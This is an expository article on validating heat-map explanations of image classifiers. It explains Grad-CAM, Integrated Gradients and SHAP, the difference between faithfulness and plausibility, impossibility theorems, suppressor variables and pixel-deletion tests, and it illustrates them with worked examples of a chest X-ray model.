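# Validating the visual explanations of AI models against the domains they serve

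## What a visual explanation claims and what it can be checked against

Explainable AI research tries to describe the behaviour of machine-learning models in terms people can understand. For models that work on images, it usually produces a visual explanation, which is a picture offered as the reason for the model's answer. Most are heat maps (also called saliency maps), which overlay colours on the image to show how much importance an algorithm assigns to each part. Others show a similar image from the training data beside the new one, or alter the new image until the model changes its answer. Many visual explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after training, for a model that was not built to provide explanations.

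Interest in visual explanations grew with deep neural networks, because nobody can read their millions of numerical parameters as a chain of reasons. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggested that a network that predicts a condition from a scan could also show the doctor which part of the image led to the prediction, so that the doctor can learn the model's weaknesses and compensate for them.

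A model gives a chest X-ray a 0.91 probability of pneumonia, and the heat map is red over the lower right lung. A radiologist also sees a cloudy patch there. The X-ray has a small marker in one corner that the hospital uses for portable scans. Because the sickest patients tend to get portable scans, the marker predicts pneumonia in the training data without having any medical connection to it. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

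One could judge whether the heat map is correct by comparing it with the computation inside the model or with the radiologist's own reading of the film, or by comparing the diagnoses that radiologists reach with and without it. These comparisons need different data and can give opposite results for the same heat map.

### How the pictures are produced

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell, that is, how much the score for "pneumonia" would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It averages these gradients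 over the $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map, adds the maps together using the weights, and sets negative results to zero (the operation ReLU):

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A toy network with two feature maps of four cells each illustrates the arithmetic. The gradients for the first map are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, which average to a weight of 0.5. Those for the second are −0.2, −0.4, −0.2 and 0, which average to a weight of −0.2.

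| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Lower right | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The upper left cell comes out red. The lower left cell counted against pneumonia, but the heat map shows it the same way as a cell with no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because these probably belong to other classes and because the maps located objects less well when they were included. The heat map is also coarse. In the networks they used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. The smooth contours on the screen come from interpolation between the cells.

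Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, assigns importance to single pixels. It compares the image $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image. A program moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, computes at each step how sensitive the output $F$ is to each pixel, and accumulates the results:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

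Averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline can capture an input's effect that the gradient at the input itself misses. For example, a model might have a single input and an output that equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient gives the input no credit. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average, 0.5, times the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

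In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the resulting error is within 5 percent and lists the choice of baseline as an open research question. The choice matters on an X-ray because the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is zero for any pixel as black as the baseline, so that pixel gets no attribution however the model uses it. Air looks dark on a chest film, including air that has leaked out around a collapsed lung.

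Occlusion produces a heat map without using gradients. A program covers one patch of the image, runs the model again, records how far the score falls, and moves on to the next patch. The heat map shows the fall in score at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues, who trace the idea to Zeiler and Fergus, showed a photograph of a cat and a dog for which Grad-CAM and occlusion gave very similar maps. Occlusion with a grid of 14 by 14 patches takes 196 extra runs of the model, while Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

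The remaining kinds explain a prediction with other images or with words instead of colouring the image. A program can find a similar example by comparing the list of numbers that the model computes for the new film, shortly before its answer, with the lists for the training films. It then displays the nearest film with its known diagnosis. A prototype works in much the same way, except that the stored image (or part of one) represents a whole class. A generator makes a counterfactual image by changing the film little by little until the model's answer flips from pneumonia to healthy, and the reader compares the two versions. Concept scores use the expert's own vocabulary. A program learns from images that experts have labelled with terms such as "irregular margin", then reports how strongly each term applies to a new image and, in some versions, how far the term moved the prediction. Some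 developers build concepts or prototypes into the model itself, so that the model uses them to compute its prediction.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly compare these kinds of explanation in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl. Their example is a hypothetical model that sorts tumour images into five types. They suggest that a near miss could show the subtle differences between two similar-looking types, which the model has trouble telling apart. But the alternatives to heat maps add another component that can fail. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, point out that generated images often contain artefacts, and that it is unclear whether these come from the generator or from something the model has learned. They add that sets of concepts are expensive to collect and may be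 incomplete or inaccurate.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it agrees with what domain experts consider the right evidence. Its usefulness is its measured effect on a task that a person has to do. Terms vary by author. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses "correctness" for faithfulness and "coherence" for plausibility, and the Dagstuhl report uses "fidelity" in preference to "faithfulness". Timo Speith told the seminar that he had counted nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications.

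The chest film shows that a heat map can be faithful to the model without being plausible to a radiologist, and plausible without being faithful. If the model has learned to respond to the marker, a faithful heat map colours the corner of the film, and any radiologist will find it absurd. A method that colours whatever has strong contrast would colour the cloudy patch whether or not the model had used it, and the radiologist would approve. Nauta and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some heat maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and involves no classifier.

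A map may also be faithful and plausible but not help the radiologist, because the patch is large and the radiologist had already found it before seeing the map. A map can also be useful without being faithful or plausible. Suppose it colours a region near the top of the lung that had no effect on the model's score and that no expert would connect with this pneumonia. The radiologist looks there a second time and notices a small nodule. If that happened on enough films, a trial would correctly record better detection.

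Sokol and Vogt (2024) note in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that an explanation can be correct but unsuitable for the task. They also warn against relying on users' own reports, since an explanation can persuade people that they understand a model when they do not. They compare this to a well-known experiment in which people at a copying machine accepted an empty reason for letting someone else go first. Satisfaction ratings can therefore contradict performance tests. For the same reason, Stumpf and colleagues distinguish self-reported understanding from observed understanding, and trust from reliance, which researchers can measure by counting how often people switch to the model's answer.

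Which property of an explanation matters most depends on who is using it. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, contrasts an engineer looking for faults in a model, who needs a faithful explanation, with a layperson using the model for advice, who may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. An auditor's needs are closer to the engineer's. A radiologist with a queue of films is harder to place because she wants help with the patient but also has to know when to overrule the model, and an unfaithful map gives her no grounds for doing so.

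### Four cases behind one map

Many evaluations amount to showing heat maps to an expert and asking whether they look right. The trouble with this procedure becomes clear once one writes down what the expert cannot see. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model relies either on the cloudy patch or on the marker, and that the heat map shows one or the other. (A real model may well use both.)

| | Map shows the patch | Map shows the marker |
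|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the patch | Sound model, faithful map | Sound model, faulty map |
| Model relies on the marker | Unsound model, faulty map | Unsound model, faithful map |

The radiologist can see what the map highlights but not what the model responds to. A map that highlights the patch reassures her, but the model may still be responding to the marker. If the map highlights the marker, she is alarmed but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the method that drew the map. Nauta and colleagues trace this second ambiguity through several earlier papers and conclude that visual inspection cannot resolve it.

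An expert's approval of a visual explanation is evidence about the model only if someone has already established, by other means, that the method is faithful. Suppose that, of 100 models, 80 are sound and rely on the patch, while 20 are unsound and rely on the marker. A method that shows the true region nine times in ten will place 74 maps on the patch, 72 of them correctly, so a map on the patch indicates a sound model 97 percent of the time. Of the 26 maps on the marker, 18 expose an unsound model and 8 are errors of the method. A second method always colours the patch because the patch is bright. All 100 of its maps look right, but only 80 of the models are sound, so the maps add nothing to what was known before they were drawn. A panel of radiologists asked to rate the two methods would still prefer the second, because all 100 of its maps look plausible, compared with 74 from the first.

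Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this difficulty when trying to test their own method. They considered comparing heat maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects, but an object's surroundings can also be useful evidence, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or side effects of altering the data. They instead proposed axioms that any attribution method should satisfy. One requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Another requires that two models with identical outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions.

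Axioms rule out some attribution methods but can leave more than one. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while an older method from economics, which also obeys the axioms, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result over the other seemed somewhat subjective. They argued that Integrated Gradients was unique within a certain family of methods, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer new sets of axioms instead. So even when a heat map is meant to show only what the model computed, there may not be a single correct one.

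### Where, and not what

Even if the red region is the part of the film that the model relied on, the map doesn't show what the model found there. Longo and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a twenty-year-old "young adult", with a heat map that highlights the teeth. The cue could be that the teeth are white or that the person is smiling. On the chest film, red over the lower lung could refer to the density of the tissue, the level edge of a pool of fluid, or a tube that a nurse inserted after the diagnosis. The tube would be a shortcut, but a radiologist could not detect it by comparing the marked region with the expected one, because the tube lies inside both.

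Theissler (2024), in *Explaining is not enough*, calls this the non-inherent semantics problem. He grants that location can be a sufficient explanation for everyday photographs, where the viewer recognises the object at once, but not for images that are not self-explanatory or for most data recorded over time. Medical images vary. Highlighting can point out a fracture line, but an enlarged heart is a matter of proportion, so colouring the heart red adds little to the word "enlarged". When the highlighting does not show what the model found in a region, the radiologist will tend to assume it found what she would have found.

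Sharper maps help a little in identifying which property the network used. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that a coarse map on a cat did not reveal why the network had answered "tiger cat", so they combined it with a finer-grained method that brought out the stripes. The viewer still has to judge that the stripes mattered, and not the colour between them. Concept scores and counterfactual images are more direct, since a concept score names the property and a counterfactual image shows the change that matters.

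### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real task, such as diagnosing patients, or a shortened version of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted these trials to include explanations made by people for comparison. For a chest film, that might be a circle a colleague drew around the patch.

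Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks. Participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy for quality instead of people, such as how few features an explanation contains. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation being tested, and they listed as an open problem which proxies predict success in which applications.

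Results at one level may not carry over to another. Liao and colleagues cite a study which found that asking people to predict a model's output was a poor guide to how well explanations served them in real tasks, and Sokol and Vogt report that trials with real experts, models and data can come out very differently from simplified ones. Nauta and colleagues, however, collect arguments against relying on user studies, which are hard to replicate and favour simple explanations close to what users expect over methods that follow the network more closely. These arguments are partly about different properties. A trial with radiologists measures usefulness but not faithfulness, however well it is run. Faithfulness is the target of tests that delete pixels and record the score, without involving radiologists.

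Nauta and colleagues examined how researchers evaluated new explanation methods, visual and otherwise, in 312 papers from 2014 to 2020. They found that 33 percent of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58 percent included some quantitative evaluation. Only 22 percent reported a user study, and 23 percent of those studies involved domain experts, which is about 16 papers, or one in twenty of the total. Seventy-three papers measured exactly one of the twelve properties in the review's scheme, often plausibility. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent.

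These figures cover inventors' tests of their own methods, as reported at twelve large computer-science conferences. The sample excludes radiology journals, where clinicians test methods that others have invented, so the count understates how much testing with experts takes place. But it suggests that most methods reached clinicians without any such testing. Similarly, Theissler reports that four of about 60 methods for explaining models of time-series data had gone through a user study.

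### What the field itself lists as unsolved

The 2023 manifesto by Longo and colleagues lists 27 open problems, three of which concern evaluation. User studies are too rare; in one survey of research on counterfactual explanations, 36 of 127 works had involved people. Researchers have no agreed set of measures for comparing results across studies. The studies that do involve people often have unrepresentative samples, weak statistics and poor reproducibility. The manifesto proposes AI-driven "virtual participants" as one remedy. Sokol and Vogt thought a similar plan, replacing human participants with large language models, was unlikely to produce meaningful results because each setting in which people use explanations is too particular. Their objection seems right for decisions in radiology, because the study is meant to find out how a tired radiologist responds to a red patch.

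Two years later, participants in the Dagstuhl seminar named three challenges: how to balance technical rigour against human concerns when choosing what to assess, how to measure the chosen criteria consistently, and how to fit both to the intended use. They also proposed that researchers check fidelity and stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) before recruiting anyone for a user study. For the tumour images, they sketched an experiment in which experts correct the model's answers on 20 images, about three of which the model gets wrong, while a control group does the same without explanations. They did not decide whether to tell the experts the model's true accuracy or a preset figure such as 95 percent.

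## Mathematical limits on what a heat map can show

People use heat maps to answer "what if" questions. A radiologist who sees red over the hospital's marker infers that the pneumonia score would drop without it. If the marker has no colour, she infers that removing it would make no difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients, such inferences may be no better than guesses.

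### Same score, different behaviour

The theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness is the sum rule already met with Integrated Gradients, except that the attributions $\Phi_j$ now add up to the output for the input $x$ minus the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$, which can be a single black image or the whole training set:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

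Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions of each feature, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. It requires that feature $j$ receive the same attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, given mild smoothness conditions. So does SHAP, which adapts the Shapley value from economics. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes each time, and averages over all possible orders.

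The theorem also applies only if the class of models is rich enough. For any behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, the class must contain models that combine it with straight-line pieces further away. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces. Linear models don't meet it, and their attributions do reveal the behaviour. Finally, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values the user is asking about, as a black image normally does.

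A model with a single pixel is enough to see why the theorem holds. Completeness then requires the pixel's attribution to equal the output at its actual brightness minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the brightness is 0.8, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know how the output changes between brightnesses of 0.7 and 0.9. Here are four possible models, each linear between the values shown.

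| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Attribution | Behaviour near 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Flat |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Rising |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | Falling |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Rising |

The pixel has an attribution of 0 in models A, B and C, although brightening it slightly would leave the score unchanged in A, raise it in B and lower it in C. Models B and D behave identically near 0.8, but the pixel's attribution differs between them. Changing the slope of the line between 0 and 0.7 can produce any attribution without changing the behaviour near 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every local behaviour can be combined with every attribution value in this way. Linearity extends the argument to many pixels, because one can build the model as a sum of one-pixel functions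 and adjust each slope separately.

Suppose a user sees an attribution of 0 and has to decide whether the pixel matters. Any rule based only on the attribution must treat A and B alike. If the rule leads the user to say the pixel matters 30 percent of the time, the user will be right about B 30 percent of the time and about A 70 percent of the time. In general, the rule's worst-case sensitivity (how often it detects an effect that exists) and worst-case specificity (how often it correctly reports none) cannot add up to more than 100 percent, a total that random guessing without the heat map would also reach.

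Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to a published analysis of cancer trials, in which eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero were taken to have no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative survival. A value of zero does not justify that conclusion without further assumptions about the model.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist in the class, but training might rarely produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived cases. First, they considered one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that for suitable baselines the sign of the attribution contradicts the model's direction between 25 and 50 percent of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables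 and three of small images. They varied one feature by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether the attribution correctly predicted the output's direction or sensitivity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

The image experiments sampled ten single pixels per test, and a single pixel seldom has much influence on an image classifier. The results are therefore weak evidence about a large red region in a heat map of a chest X-ray, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

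The theorem does not cover methods that lack completeness and linearity, but that is no evidence that they work. Bilodeau and colleagues give as examples the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs near the input). The gradient is always right for a small enough change, since it is the slope of the output at that point. In the experiments, these methods sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but on images they did no better than SHAP. The proof also does not cover a variant of SHAP that fills in missing features with values that fit the ones present. Grad-CAM is outside the theorem too, because its averaged gradients and discarded negative values need not add up to any change in the score.

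As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate how many runs this takes for models whose output cannot change faster than their input. Five runs can test whether changing one pixel by up to 5 percent can move the output by 1 percent, with a sensitivity of 92 percent and no false alarms. A similar guarantee for ten pixels changing together takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows by a factor of roughly 2.5 with each extra pixel, so 20 pixels would need about 200 million. These totals are for ruling out every combination of changes. A developer who already suspects the marker can paint over it and run the model once, though the altered film may look unlike anything in the training data.

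### A feature that helps without informing

Attributions can mislead even when the model is so simple that anyone can see what it does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a task in which the answer $z$ is either 1 or −1, say for disease and health. Noise $s$, which has nothing to do with the disease, contaminates the measurement. The model receives $x_1 = z + s$ and $x_2 = s$, and computes

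$$x_1 - x_2 = (z + s) - s = z$$

The model is always right. It needs $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$, even though predictions from $x_2$ alone would be no better than a coin toss. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor. On a chest film, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a patch of lung and $x_2$ the brightness of an empty corner. The exposure setting shifts both, so subtracting the corner's brightness from the patch's leaves the part due to the lung.

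Take a patient with the disease ($z = 1$) and noise of $s = 2$. The inputs are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the output is 1. The model's gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere, so with a baseline of zero Integrated Gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (3 - 0)\times 1 = 3 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (2 - 0)\times(-1) = -2$$

The attributions of 3 and −2 add up to 1, as completeness requires. SHAP gives the same result. Switching on $x_1$ first takes the output from 0 to 3, and switching on $x_2$ then brings it down to 1. In the opposite order, the output goes from 0 to −2 and then up to 1, so $x_1$ again contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −2.

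A reader of these scores would conclude that $x_2$ is fairly strong evidence against disease. Repeating the calculation for other patients who all have the disease and an output of 1 shows what the score actually measures.

| Noise $s$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

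The attribution of $x_2$ is always $-s$. In the last row, $x_2$ looks like evidence for the disease as strong as $x_1$ only because the noise happened to be negative.

Counterfactuals have the same problem. For the patient with inputs 3 and 2, the smallest change that brings the model to the point of switching its answer is to lower $x_1$ to 2.5 and raise $x_2$ to 2.5. Half of that change is to a feature that carries no information about the disease.

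Wilming and colleagues also worked out a more general case, in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. For one of the settings they plot (noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, correlation of 0.8), the best possible classifier gives the uninformative feature slightly more weight than the informative one. Keeping only the top-scoring features would not solve the problem, since a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the feature whose noise it reduces. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all assigned importance to the suppressor. The few methods that assigned it none all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the example above.

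How much this matters for real images is uncertain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect is hard to estimate and probably differs considerably between domains. Real suppressors may also carry a little information about the answer, which would make it unclear what score they should get.

### Correct for what purpose

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) draw on these examples to argue more broadly that nobody can call an explanation correct or incorrect before stating what it is for. They say most methods began as an algorithm, which then served as the definition of importance. They want developers to start from what a particular user needs to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design and test a method. They acknowledge that no formal proof can establish that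 the formal problem matches what the user meant, and suggest that people from several professions settle it together.

They consider three uses for explanations: checking models and data for faults, discovering new associations, and choosing what to change in the world. In their view, all three assume that a highlighted feature is statistically associated with the true answer. They make this assumption a requirement, called the statistical association property, which allows a method to give a feature a nonzero score only if that association exists. Suppressors have no such association, so any method that gives them nonzero scores violates the property.

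A heat map might be red in the corner of the chest film because the model exploits the hospital's marker, or because it uses the empty background to correct for exposure. The first model is likely to fail at another hospital, while the second may be more accurate because of the correction. A radiologist who rejects every model whose heat map is red in the corner will discard some good ones. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, draw the same distinction for watermarks on photographs. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, where a nonzero weight on an applicant's sex may mean that the model discriminates, or that it is removing the influence of sex from some other feature.

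They add that the usual faithfulness scores cannot reveal the problem, because highlighting a suppressor raises them. These scores typically measure how much worse the model performs when a feature is removed. Suppose the noise in the example has mean zero and variance 4. The full model makes no errors. Without $x_2$ it outputs $z + s$, and its mean squared error rises to 4. Without $x_1$ it outputs $-s$, and the error rises to 5. By this measure the suppressor is nearly as important as the feature that contains the answer, so a heat map that highlights both gets a high score.

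The high score for $x_2$ can be defended because the model does use $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1, and a developer who deleted $x_2$ as irrelevant would make the model's predictions much worse. An explanation that left it out would be unfaithful to the model. Haufe and colleagues accept part of this argument. They count a developer who wants to prune unused features as a legitimate user of explanations, and they agree that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses.

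But they also question what "using" a feature means here. In the data, $x_2$ never changes alone. When the noise rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same. Across patients, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$. So the model is sensitive to $x_2$ if someone edits its value in a file, but not if someone retakes the film with a different exposure. Editing the value tests the model's computation, while retaking the film reflects how films arise in the hospital, and no one can infer the effect of a retake from the model alone.

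The disagreement is therefore over whether the heat map should describe the model or the domain, and no single map can always do both. For example, the input (3, 2) and the baseline (3, 0) differ only in $x_2$ and produce outputs of 1 and 3, respectively. Because the outputs differ, Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom for pairs that differ in a single feature requires $x_2$ to receive credit, but the statistical association property forbids it.

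Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) seek a compromise in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, then measures how each feature varies with the simple model's output in similar training examples. They use the output rather than the true label because using the label "would explain the task, not the model". The method needs the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished product may not have. It also gives a suppressor a score of zero, which a radiologist would want but which would mislead a developer who is pruning features.

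An example in the same paper shows a weakness in the association requirement. The answer is positive if two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign and negative if their signs differ. The model receives $s_1 + d$, $s_2 - d$ and the noise $d$. LIME, SHAP and the gradient all assign importance to $d$, while PatternLocal assigns it almost none. However, neither of the other two inputs is associated with the answer on its own, because knowing one signal does not reveal whether the other has the same sign. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out crediting any of the three inputs, so the only correct explanation would be a blank one. A single pixel is often in this position, since its brightness means little without its neighbours. Wilming and colleagues had already noted that interactions between features call for a different definition of importance.

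It may be most practical for the radiologist and the auditor to ask separately what the model responds to and whether that feature predicts pneumonia. A map of what the model responds to can point to the corner of the film. Someone can then check in the training data whether films with the marker more often come from patients with pneumonia. Neither result alone distinguishes a shortcut from a suppressor.

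### When equally good models disagree

The limits so far concern a fixed model, but developers can train the same network twice, from different random starting points, and get two equally accurate models that work differently. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint of May 2026, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that, as a result, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, stable if it stays the same for every model, and complete if it leaves no ties. (This last property is unrelated to the completeness of Bilodeau and colleagues.)

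The premise is that, for any two features in a correlated group, some good models rank them in opposite orders. Suppose two features always have nearly the same value. One model computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Their predictions hardly differ, but when both inputs are 1, the attributions are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first model and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of them.

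The proof takes only a few lines, and the premise contains all the substance. Caraker and colleagues, who are independent researchers, checked the proof with the software Lean. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise, but not that the premise holds for a particular kind of model. Their account of earlier work is not always reliable. For example, they write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

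They argue that the premise must hold when two features are interchangeable in the data and the class of models is not built to favor either one. Swapping the features in a good model then gives an equally good model with the attributions exchanged. As evidence that the problem is common, they report unstable importance rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

Pixels only partly fit the premise. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but they are not interchangeable for a convolutional network, whose detectors respond to patterns of adjacent pixels. Swapping two pixels in the input usually gives a function that no such network would learn, so the symmetry argument fails. The preprint also concerns the overall importance of features in a model, not maps of single images. The short proof would still apply to one film if two good networks ranked the same two pixels in opposite orders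 on it. But because radiologists read regions rather than rankings of pixels, this would hardly matter if both pixels lay in the same cloudy patch.

This instability would matter if the two features were the patch and the marker. They tend to occur together at the hospital that supplied the training data, so a network that relies on one may be about as accurate there as a network that relies on the other. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained models, which gives stable results and reports ties between interchangeable features. If 20 of 25 networks rely on the patch and five on the marker, the averaged map will show mostly the patch, which fairly summarizes the group. But if the hospital has installed one of the five, the averaged map hides that network's reliance on the marker, which is the fault an auditor is looking for. The differences between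 networks are therefore worth preserving when checking a particular model.

*Signal or noise*, an evaluation of attribution methods for networks that read electrocardiograms, offers some evidence from data in which neighbouring values are also correlated. Networks that differed only in their random seed all performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged 0.52, and 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm. Two networks can be similarly accurate without being identical, so each map could still be faithful to its own network. A slight shift in the highlighting within the same wave of the heartbeat would also lower the correlation, though a cardiologist might not regard it as a different explanation.

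## Tests that alter the image or the model

Researchers can test whether a heat map is faithful to a model without consulting a radiologist. They can remove the pixels the map highlights and see whether the model's score falls, or change the model and see whether the map changes too.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

In a deletion test, a program ranks the pixels of an image by their importance in the heat map. It blackens the top 10 percent, runs the model on the damaged image, records the score for the original answer, and repeats with the next 10 percent. The scores are then plotted against the share of the image removed. If the map has found the pixels that the model relies on, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha,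 Cohen and colleagues, 2026) credits both tests to 2018 work by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko.

Suppose two heat maps rank the thirds of a chest film in different orders.

| Share of the film removed | Pneumonia score, map A | Pneumonia score, map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One third | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Two thirds | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Joining the points for map A with straight lines gives an area of

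$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2}+0.50+0.20+\tfrac{0.10}{2}\right)=0.40$$

The same sum for map B is 0.63. Map A put the most influential third first, so it gets the better result.

The test works less well when an image contains several pieces of evidence that would each be enough for the model's prediction. If both lungs are cloudy, covering one may leave the pneumonia score almost unchanged, and a map that colours only that lung will score badly even though the model responds to it. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* and also show that the tests can fail to penalise a map for colouring too much. On an image from a synthetic set of handwritten digits, they compared a map that highlighted about 25 percent of the pixels with one that highlighted 89 percent, including parts that the model clearly did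 not use. The insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and the deletion scores also hardly differed. Their own measure subtracts the highlighted share of the image, which gives 0.617 for the compact map and −0.019 for the large one. This subtraction favours small regions, so the measure suits a fracture line better than an enlarged heart.

### The problem of unfamiliar images

A more general objection is that a network trained on whole films had no images with black blocks in its training data, so its score may fall because the altered image is unlike those films, not because the evidence is gone. On a chest film, a black block might even resemble the air around a collapsed lung, which would lower the pneumonia score by suggesting a different condition.

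Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their network correctly classified 76.68 percent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday images. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and more than four fifths of the original fall was due to the unfamiliar look of the images.

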